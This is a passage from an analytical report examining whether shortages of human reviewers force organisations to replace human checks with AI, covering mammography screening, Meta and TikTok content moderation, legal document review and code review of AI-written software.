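A programme can also qualify more kinds of staff to read mammograms. The NHS lets specially trained radiographers read them alongside doctors, according to Warren and colleagues. A shortage of radiologists therefore need not cause a shortage of readers, although radiographers take time to train too and may also be scarce.

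In New York, by contrast, the argument has been about money. Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, said at a panel discussion on 25 March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz proposed that software read the images first and radiologists check only those it found abnormal, and he expected "major savings". He also said AI could give more women access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a smaller Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a potential "game-changer".

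Scarcity may still be part of the explanation, since radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown, according to the article. But Katz spoke about how much the hospitals could save and the rules that stood in the way, and did not mention trouble hiring radiologists.

The proposal also goes further than anything in Denmark or New South Wales. In much of the United States only one radiologist reads each image, so there is often no second reader to remove, and no person would look at the images that software cleared as normal. The Spanish trial is the closest evidence, but two radiologists read every image its software did not clear, while an American hospital might use only one.

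### The radiologists' objections

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, reacted most strongly to Katz, telling Radiology Business that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Some harm is likely, since the Spanish software wrongly cleared 11 cancers. But radiologists miss cancers too, and the Spanish strategy found 30 more than double reading did. Suhail's objection is more persuasive against software that reads everything than against a system in which software clears only the safest images and radiologists use the time saved to examine the rest carefully. Katz would also let software clear images, but he promises savings, not more readers for the remaining cases.

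Another hospital executive on the panel, David Lubarsky, defended the software, saying that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000. Data from elsewhere make this plausible. The Danish radiologists found 2.6 cancers per 10,000 images that the software had rated low-risk, and the Spanish trial found 5.5. But a hospital that counted only the cancers visible on the day would make its software look safer than one that also counted those diagnosed over the next two years. In the Swedish trial, where radiologists read every image, about 16 women in 10,000 were still diagnosed with cancer in the two years after a negative screening.

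Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, disputed the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiology staff account for less than 1 per cent of the system's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would not fix its finances. Up to $92 million still matters to a system expecting a $1.2 billion deficit, but hospitals could not save all of it while they needed radiologists for biopsies and abnormal scans. Brunner also argued that the technology wasn't ready and that lawyers and legislators would resist the change.

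Radiologists have an interest in keeping their jobs, and they have heard predictions of their replacement before. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace them, but the number of American radiologists has since grown. His failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates for their replacement, but a weak argument against current software, which researchers have tested on hundreds of thousands of women.

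European programmes also face legal obstacles. Hovda and colleagues consider replacing one reader the most radical step now possible, because European guidelines recommend double reading and the EU's AI Act appears to require human oversight of medical decisions. They add that regulators still have to define oversight and might one day let software clear low-risk images alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, say that a programme should first have automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software. A programme could start that monitoring by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Checking one in twenty would have required about a thousand readings from the Spanish radiologists, compared with the nearly 40,000 that the AI strategy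 saved.

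## Checks removed where reviewers were available

Breast-screening programmes said they had too few radiologists when they turned to software. Meta and TikTok, however, have cut human review while they and their contractors employed thousands of trained reviewers. American law firms also handed much of their document review to software when many lawyers could not find work.

### Meta's plan

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would shift much more of its content moderation to AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It gave accuracy, speed and language coverage as its reasons, and did not mention difficulty finding moderators. People would still design and test the systems and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled. Meta did not promise that a person would hear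 appeals over the removal of an individual post. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta didn't say how many contract workers it would cut.

The change seems to be happening faster than the announcement suggested. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a *Financial Times* report that large language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. For some types of content, Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten by the end of 2026. A second summary, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, says Meta replaced that half in 2025. If so, much of the change came before the announcement.

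The *Financial Times* also reported that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year, which its sources said would help pay for AI. Meta denies that cost was the reason and points to quality. It plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure this year, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The size of the saving doesn't settle whether cost was the reason, because a company can want to save money and also believe that its software is better.

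### The contractors' staff

The Barcelona contractor that laid off 2,062 people in 2025 was a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus. A minority union calls the redundancies retaliation and has asked a court to cancel them. The Straits Times reports that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026) reports that the court paused its ruling in November 2026 while it sought the contract with Meta.

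The contractor Covalen made about 300 people redundant in Dublin in late 2025. In April 2026 it put around 700 more jobs at risk, out of some 2,000 in the city. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) attributes the second round to Meta's decision to use fewer outside suppliers. A union official told RTÉ that outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition".

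The most recent cuts are in Portugal. RTP's *Accenture prepara saída de 17% dos trabalhadores em Portugal* (2026) describes a voluntary exit programme that Accenture opened in November 2026 for the teams that do this work for Meta. Accenture expected about 950 posts to go by early 2027, about two-thirds of the 1,400 people whom Jornal Económico's *Greve na Accenture regista hoje adesão “muito grande”, diz sindicato* (2026) counts in the affected group. Accenture told Jornal de Negócios (2026) that the client's demand for these services had changed significantly.

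These cuts add up to about 4,000 jobs, not all of them in moderation, because Covalen's staff also label data and help train AI. But a contractor that invites most of a trained team to leave is not short of people, at least for that team's work.

A company that lays off reviewers could still be short of people for other work. In Covalen's first round of redundancies, the company found new roles mainly for staff with long service or sought-after European languages, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). If so, the reviewers who were hardest to replace were the most likely to keep their jobs, the opposite of what one would expect if scarcity had caused the cuts.

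Software may also explain less of the Barcelona layoffs than of the later ones. In 2025 Meta narrowed its automatic searches to illegal content and the most severe violations. A platform that looks for fewer kinds of violation needs fewer reviewers even if its software does not improve.

### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta's central claim is that its new systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing its rules, and find 10 per cent more real violations. In early results, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and uses a system only if it consistently does better than current methods.

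If these figures hold in everyday use, they justify replacing many moderators regardless of their pay. In the Nairobi example, human review would have cost more than software even if the moderators had been unpaid.

The average improvement is fairly modest, though. Suppose that reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100 of them. (Social Media Today reports that Meta put the share of correct removals in late 2025 at over 90 per cent on Facebook and over 87 per cent on Instagram, but those figures include removals by software.) The new system finds 10 per cent more violations, so it correctly removes 990 posts instead of 900. If "13 per cent fewer mistakes" refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10 to 8.7 per cent, and the system wrongly removes about 94 posts. If it refers to the number of mistakes, the system wrongly removes 87. Either way, the number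 of people with good reason to appeal falls by no more than 13 per cent.

Meta's public statements don't give the number of posts, the languages or the balance between wrongful removals and missed violations, all of which an outsider would need to judge the comparison. They also don't make clear which people the 13 per cent refers to, since the March documents mention experienced reviewers and the later statement mentions only "humans". Software would outperform the moderators in India who had about 19 seconds per item more easily than a specialist with five minutes. A platform that had set such a tight quota would be partly responsible for the errors that made its software look good.

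It is also unclear which model Meta tested. According to the *Financial Times*, the company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model might not apply to the other.

### What employees report

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much less favourable account that Meta employees gave *The Guardian* in November. They described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or even half of their former staff, and one had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. "You are trying to gut all human reviewers," one employee said. Employees also said that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake.

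Both accounts could be true. Suppose four-fifths of the test posts are in languages where the software makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes than people, and the rest are in languages where it makes 35 per cent more. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the software makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.87). A company looking at the average would see an improvement even as an employee who handled complaints in Amharic saw the service get worse.

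The employees' evidence also has weaknesses. The employees are anonymous, some may fear for their jobs, and people who handle complaints see the software's failures far more often than its successes. Their accounts can show that certain errors occur, but not that errors have become more common.

Meta's best argument from a shortage of reviewers also concerns language. It says that the new systems work in the languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any language as needed. In a language that no moderator spoke, even mediocre software may be better than nothing. This is a reason to add software where there were no reviewers, but it doesn't explain why contractors in Dublin and Portugal are cutting reviewers they already had.

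The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, argued in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that better AI could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare people from the worst material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Results broken down by language would do the most to settle the disagreement between Meta and its employees.

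Meta's regular statistics may become a less useful check on its moderation software. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it will use AI to help measure how common prohibited content is. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, the measurement may miss the same posts that the removal missed. The measure is already sensitive to who labels the posts. Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent in one quarter, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. A random sample that people label without seeing the software's answer would be a better check, but Meta would have to keep enough skilled reviewers to label it.

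### TikTok

TikTok has cut its European moderation teams in several stages. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports cuts of about 300 people in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London during 2025. On 1 July 2026 the company announced that it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 per cent of its staff there. Most are in the department responsible for moderation and safety in Europe, the Middle East and Latin America.

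The Irish cuts go beyond front-line moderators. According to the workers' union, they also threaten the jobs of the people who write the rules, experts on particular countries and languages, and specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm. TikTok could train new front-line staff in weeks if it reversed the cuts, but it would need years to develop specialists like these.

TikTok announced the London cuts in August 2025, saying that it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more AI. The Communication Workers Union objected that the software was not ready, and that the company had announced the cuts shortly before staff were due to vote on recognizing a union. TikTok rejected the accusation of union-busting. If avoiding a union was part of the motive, the moderators lost their jobs partly for a reason unrelated to a shortage of moderators or the quality of the software.

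TikTok also says in Elton (2026), *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that automated systems made more than 97 per cent of its removals in the second quarter of 2026, when it removed over 188 million videos. The remaining 3 per cent would be more than 5 million videos. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. The 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how well they did this, because it excludes the videos that people checked and left up.

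Some of the work went to other people. TikTok said in 2025 that other European offices and outside contractors would take over work from London, and Israel reports that part of the European work has moved to lower-cost countries. Neither gives an amount, so it is unclear what share of the lost jobs went to software. The difference matters because a video still gets a human check if a moderator in another country reviews it.

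The reports that the EU requires from large platforms could provide an estimate. If TikTok had as many Dutch-speaking moderators, including contractors, after the Dutch layoffs as before, it probably moved the work. If it had fewer moderators but no fewer Dutch videos, software took over or the remaining moderators had less time for each video. In either case, TikTok had people who could do the work, since it was employing them when it decided to lay them off.

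### Document review in litigation

Lawyers went through a similar change more than a decade earlier and left a better public record of their reasons. In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A large case can involve millions of emails. Law firms commonly hired licensed temporary lawyers, known as contract lawyers, to do the first review. These lawyers marked each document as relevant or irrelevant and set aside confidential communications between lawyer and client.

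Such lawyers were plentiful. Nine months after graduating, only about 55 per cent of Americans who finished law school in 2011 had a long-term, full-time job that required a law licence, according to the American Bar Association. Contract work often paid poorly by the standards of the profession. David Lola, who reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden in North Carolina, earned $25 an hour.

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of software to find relevant documents among about three million emails in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case. His was the first published American court opinion to approve such use. Senior lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 documents, along with others they found by keyword, and the software would learn from these to rank the rest. The lawyers would then correct its choices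 in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would read a random sample of the documents the software had rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed.

The defendant wanted to review only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest and hand over the relevant ones, because reviewing that many would cost about $200,000, or $5 each. Judge Peck refused to fix that limit in advance, since nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would fall below it. He approved the method itself for five reasons, none of which was a shortage of lawyers: the two sides had agreed to use software, there were too many documents to read one by one, the method was better than the alternatives, it cost less, and the process was open to inspection.

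Peck relied partly on a 2011 paper by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*. They compared the two methods on five tasks from a public research exercise.

| Average over five tasks | Software-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 77% | 59% |
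| Share of selected documents that were relevant | 85% | 32% |

With the software, people had to read only about 2 per cent of the documents. The comparison favoured software somewhat, because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams in the exercise, and Cormack belonged to one of them. But they published the tasks, the error rates and how they had settled disagreements, so critics could see what they had done. Meta has published far less about its own comparison.

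Another study, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot (2010), showed how inconsistent human reviewers were. It examined a review for which Verizon had used 225 lawyers for about four months. Two new teams reread a sample of 5,000 documents, and each marked as relevant only about half of the documents that the first lawyers had. Two software systems agreed with the original review at least as well as the new teams did. These results weaken the argument that software replaced a reliable human check, though they don't prove that the software was right.

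Courts soon treated the question as settled. Peck wrote in 2015 that judges would let a party use such software if it wanted to, and in 2016 he refused to make New York City use it when the city didn't want to, so the choice rests with the party doing the review. By 2025 many firms were using large language models, which need less training on examples. A lawyer describes what counts as relevant, the model labels each document and gives an explanation, and lawyers check samples. Relativity, a leading supplier of review software, announced in October 2025 that its standard package would include its language-model tool from early 2026, which would remove the extra charge as a reason not to use it.

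A lawyer must still sign the response to a discovery request after a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers usually check documents that may be confidential, because a mistaken disclosure is hard to undo. The software has mainly replaced the first reading, which could be quite mechanical. Lola made this argument in a lawsuit over unpaid overtime, which employers do not owe to people who are practising law. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2015 because, on Lola's account, the job consisted of services that "a machine could have provided".

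### Turnover and harm as costs

Human checks can therefore be removed without a shortage of reviewers. One might reply that moderators were available only in a limited sense, because the platforms had to keep replacing those who quit or became ill. On this view, the workforce was always close to a shortage, and software offered a way to avoid one.

Turnover probably doesn't cost enough to explain the cuts. In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of moderators left each month and training took two months, an operator had about 105 trainees for every 1,000 trained moderators. If trainees earn the same wage, turnover adds about a tenth to the wage bill, plus the cost of recruiting and teaching them. Halving turnover would save about 5 per cent of wages, which would rarely persuade an operator to choose people over much cheaper software.

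The legal cost of psychological harm also looks small beside the reported savings. Meta's 2020 settlement in the United States was a one-time cost of $52 million, while the new systems would reportedly save it billions every year. Pending cases could raise that legal cost, but even a high cost would be a reason to stop employing moderators, not evidence that Meta couldn't find them.

The harm to moderators can also be a moral reason for removing human checks. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that suit software, and some former moderators agree. If this were the main reason, the cuts would probably fall mostly on the teams that see such material. The reports on Covalen and Accenture don't break the cuts down by the type of material reviewed, so it is hard to tell whether they did.

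Turnover and harm don't explain the other cases very well. Contract lawyers mostly read business emails, and the poor job market gave them little reason to quit. In 2025 Meta also began to automate a check on whether new features might endanger young users or spread violence and falsehoods. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's own employees used to do these assessments. According to an NPR investigation carried by WYSU (2025), Meta made the change partly to move faster against competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. Fortune also reports that Zvika Krieger, Meta's former head of responsible innovation, thought some automation of these reviews would help but expected their quality to fall if the company went too far.

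## Testing the claim that scarcity forces removal

An operator that drops a human check may say that it had no choice, because there were not enough reviewers. That is true only if all of the following hold:

1. The operator must decide the cases by a deadline. Otherwise they could wait for a reviewer.
2. No feasible pay would bring in enough qualified hours in time. Otherwise the operator could hire.
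3. Less qualified or foreign reviewers would not do. Otherwise it could use them.
4. The operator can't cut the number of cases. Otherwise it could take on only what its reviewers can handle.
5. Shortening each review would make it nominal. Otherwise it could review every case more quickly.
6. The law permits removal, and the operator accepts the software's errors.

If all six hold, scarcity forces removal of the check only for the cases that the reviewers can't reach. An insurer with 500 of the 750 reviewer hours it needs can still review two-thirds of its requests.

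If the law forbids removing a check, or the operator won't accept the errors that would result, a shortage of reviewers means that either cases miss the deadline or reviewers sign them off without judging them. Counting removed checks therefore misses shortages that appear as queues or very short reviews.

### Waiting and paying

Many deadlines are rules that somebody can change or ignore. The Social Security Administration let more than 1.1 million disability claims pile up, and WISeR contractors took weeks over requests that were due in three days. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that the right to submit a patent application doesn't include a right to immediate processing. Hospitals similarly treat everybody but take the most urgent patients first.

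Waiting works well for a temporary shortage. But if 600 hours of work arrive each week and the reviewers can do 500, then after one year a new case waits more than ten weeks, and after two years it waits almost 21. Some patients will get worse in that time, so an operator with a persistent shortage can't rely on delay for long.

The premise about pay is harder to judge because operators rarely say whether no salary would attract enough reviewers or whether the salary needed would be more than the reviews are worth. Since a single operator can usually outbid its rivals, the premise is most plausible when a whole profession is short of qualified people and every employer is hiring at once.

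### Substitutes and the number of cases

Operators often set the qualifications themselves and can lower them, as the Justice Department did for temporary immigration judges. They can't do this where a state requires a licence or where the job needs a rare language. Some knowledge is scarce even without a formal requirement. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a working paper by economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 655 firms that write software. People who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews. A firm with hundreds of engineers may therefore have only a few who can properly check a given change.

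Institutions can also limit how much they are asked to review. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth, and applicants responded to such fees by filing fewer claims. In 2026 a large archive of research papers limited each author to two submissions a month. But people adapt to limits. Naito cites research showing that applications have grown longer for two decades where a patent office charges for claims but hardly for length. Limits can also be challenged, and the US patent office withdrew its 2007 limit on claims in 2009 after a court case. Courts themselves can hardly reduce their caseload by turning away people who have a right to sue.

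Having fewer cases to review is an alternative to removing human checks only if the missing cases no longer arise. TD Bank had fewer alerts, but the suspicious payments continued.

### Shorter reviews and accepted errors

A short review can still be a real check. Radiologists often read a mammogram in under half a minute and still find cancers. Quality usually declines gradually as reviewers have less time. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

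An operator with too few reviewers can check every case less thoroughly or check only some cases fully. Suppose that 1,000 cases contain 50 errors and the reviewers have half the time they need. A full review catches 80 per cent of errors and a half-length review catches 60 per cent. Half-length reviews of every case would catch 30 errors, while full reviews of a random half would catch only 20. But if software could select a half containing 80 per cent of the errors, full reviews of that half would catch 32. The operator would then do better to remove the check from the other half, even though shorter reviews of every case were possible.

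The last premise, that the operator is allowed to remove the check and accepts the errors, has a different problem. Such an operator might remove the check even without a shortage. Meta, for example, was replacing moderators with software while its contractors still employed thousands of them.

Scarcity can still matter, because it changes what the operator compares the software with. A screening programme with enough radiologists compares it with a second radiologist, while a programme that is four months behind may compare it with a longer wait and accept errors it would otherwise have refused. The shortage then helps to cause the removal of the human check without forcing it.

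Naito objects that total harm can rise even when the software is accurate. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. This is a good reason to limit the number of applications but a weaker reason to have a person review each one, since a reviewer who makes the same kind of mistakes as the software, and more of them, would not reduce the number of harmful approvals.

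### The cases against the premises

The table applies the premises to the cases described so far. "Yes" means the premise holds, and "no" means the operator had that alternative.

| Case | Deadline binds | No pay would do | No substitutes | Cases can't be cut | Shorter means nominal | Removal allowed and errors accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen breast screening | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Yes | One of two readings removed for low-risk images |
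| Meta moderation | Unknown | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Removal for many posts |
| American document review | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | First reading mostly removed |
| Cigna's PXDX | Unknown | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nominal review |
| WISeR contractors | On paper | Probably not | Partly | No | Unknown | Not for refusals | Delay |
| TD Bank | No | Probably not | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | No | Backlog and unscreened payments |
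| Immigration courts | No | Probably not | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Backlog and less experienced judges |
| Disability claims | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Delay and simpler decisions |

Copenhagen is the only case with no clear alternative to removal, but its two most important entries, pay and substitutes, are unknown. British programmes let trained radiographers read mammograms, so a substitute may have existed in Denmark too.

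In these cases, operators that could lawfully remove the human check did so, and most of the others ended up with delays, nominal review or a lower standard. TD Bank was an exception because it left payments unscreened even though the law did not allow it. The cases are not a random sample, since most became known through a scandal, a lawsuit or a research project. An operator that quietly raised pay and kept its reviewers would probably not appear among them.

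### Signs that separate scarcity from cost

*Pay rising before the removal* suggests that the operator tried to find people. Pay should rise faster than in similar jobs, because otherwise the increase may only reflect inflation. Where pay follows a national scale, as it does for NHS consultants, the lack of a rise is weaker evidence that the operator didn't try. Copenhagen, where this sign would help most, has no published pay figures.

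*Advertised but unfilled posts* are better evidence of a shortage, as long as they are funded and the pay is competitive. A manager's complaint that a team is too small does not count. TD Bank's managers made that complaint for years while the bank refused to let them hire. The number of qualified applicants per post would be better still, because slow paperwork can keep a vacancy open for months.

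One would expect an operator that is short of reviewers to move any it frees to harder cases, since their time is valuable elsewhere. Meta's contractors in Barcelona and Dublin made theirs redundant instead. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that a shortage of radiologists is leading American hospitals to buy AI for extra capacity, not to replace radiologists. That would fit with scarcity, but the claim comes from a company that sells market data to the industry, and the notice doesn't include how many radiologists moved to other work.

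*Restoring the check when supply recovers* would be strong evidence that scarcity was the reason for removing it, unless the software had failed in the meantime. None of the cases is a clear example. The nearest is TD Bank's hiring while under investigation, but the bank's incentives had changed, and there is no sign that the supply of analysts had changed too. Even after a real shortage, an operator might reasonably not restore a check if the software had proved more accurate than the reviewers.

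### When output grows faster than reviewers

In most of these cases the work grew by a few per cent a year, if it grew at all. Generative AI can increase it much faster by making it easy to produce material that people have to review. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 such activities, including patent applications, insurance claims and comments on proposed regulations. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

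Naito's argument about such growth is mathematical. The reviewers' load is the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs. Suppose that the load grows by a fraction g each year, while capacity starts at s times the load and grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its starting level. The load overtakes capacity at the time t when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t).

The load grows by a percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, so the load always exceeds capacity eventually. If an office starts with twice the capacity it needs, adds a tenth of that starting capacity every year and faces 30 per cent annual growth in its load, it runs short after 3.9 years. Doubling both its initial staff and its yearly hiring delays the shortage to 7.4 years. Halving the growth of the load to 15 per cent delays it to 9.9 years. Naito therefore prefers limits on submissions to more hiring.

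Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the simulations use assumed rather than measured growth rates. The conclusion also depends on capacity growing linearly. An operator that can expand its staff by the same percentage as the load never runs short. A platform that trains moderators in weeks might manage that for several years, but a medical specialty with almost six years of training could not. Naito also excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because outsiders can't flood a hospital with cases at almost no cost. The argument therefore gives little support to the claim that screening programmes must drop their second reader.

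In AI research, the amount of work to check could grow very quickly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much oversight such research needs, how much an organisation could provide and how much it does provide. Automation could increase the need by producing more code and experiments. It could increase capacity by freeing researchers to do more checking, or reduce it if companies employ fewer researchers or the remaining ones lose touch with the details. They add that an organisation with enough capacity may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. The paper proposes ways to track these quantities, such as recording how researchers spend their time, but it has no new data on whether the gap between needed and actual oversight is growing.

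### Measurements from software companies

The best measurements come from software, where a colleague normally reviews each programmer's changes before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

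| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the number of changes suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, that share would not reflect code that works today but will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on outages.

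The company chose to increase the number of cases, so this is not a clear example of scarcity forcing removal. Its engineers were probably short of time for review, but largely because of the company's own goal. It could have set a lower target or tied the target to how much its reviewers could handle. He and colleagues don't report whether it tried to hire more reviewers.

According to Woodruff, the 655 firms that Chen and Stratton studied responded differently, by moving people into review. After the firms adopted AI coding agents, the number of code changes rose by 35.7 per cent. As a result of the move, time spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent, while time spent writing code fell by 22.7 per cent. Approval took 56.1 per cent longer, and bug reports did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software writer, had claimed days earlier that most teams in this position approve changes without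 really reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing the paper. The firms all pay for software that analyses their engineering work, so they may be more careful than average.

The size of the increase could explain the difference. A firm with a third more changes to review can move some programmers into review and accept a delay, but a firm with three times as many would need far more reviewers than it could easily move. Two studies are not enough to establish this, and the company in He and colleagues' study was unusually keen on AI.

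Even the firms that kept their reviewers have a growing reason to drop them. Chen and Stratton estimate that output would rise by 57.8 per cent by 2031 if review stays at its current speed, but by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as much as coding. A firm that keeps human checks would then lose more in output while it waits for review than it spends on reviewers' salaries.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes made without detectable AI use throughout the study period. The rate for changes made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per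 line of code as in early 2024. But a typical regular contributor was producing nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments may have stayed level or even risen. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic, which expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with its models.

Projects seem to drop reviews selectively, saving people's time for riskier changes. In the projects examined by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that accept some changes without review, 69 per cent of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. The share of agents' changes that get a review has also been rising, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that growing output must displace reviewers.

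### Whether AI can speed up the reviewers

Reviewers can use AI too, and many say it helps them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those asked, 68 per cent said AI had made their reviews faster and 78 per cent said it had made them better. Yet 56 per cent found it harder to keep up than before colleagues began writing code with AI, and only 22 per cent found it easier.

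People who used AI for review were no less likely to struggle with the volume, and by one measure slightly more likely. The tools may still help, since overloaded reviewers have more reason to try them, but the result suggests that they sped up review by less than the work grew. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer would have had to handle about twice as many changes, just as thoroughly, to keep up.

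AI-written changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but the reviews took about 20 per cent longer to finish.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that the gains from AI shrink at the stages where people are still needed. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weight on both, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 per cent. Cheaper AI therefore makes each hour of human review more valuable.

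These figures describe recent tools, and AI assistance could improve as quickly as AI writing does. Review capacity would then also grow by a percentage each year, and Naito's argument would fail, because it assumes that assistance gives only a limited boost, which nobody has shown. But a reviewer who gets through ten times as many cases by accepting the AI's opinion has not become ten times as productive. The software is then doing the review, and the quality of that review depends on how well it checks other software.

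Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI's changes contain a flaw, and an AI checker misses 20 per cent of flaws in general. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of changes get through with a flaw. If the checker misses half of the flaws this AI makes, 5 per cent do. Researchers have found correlated errors between pairs of models, but the size of the effect in ordinary software work remains unclear. An operator can measure it by comparing how often the checker misses the AI's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that people have planted.

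Using different methods reduces the problem. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not share a language model's blind spots, though someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. Ordinary tests are less reliable. If the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, it could have made the same mistake in each. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

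In Newman and colleagues' study, one of the measures developers found most useful was having authors check their own AI-written code before asking a colleague to review it. One interviewee complained that reviewers now had more responsibility and authors had none. If authors had to find the obvious problems first, each change would need less review time, and the company could ask for this without hiring anyone.
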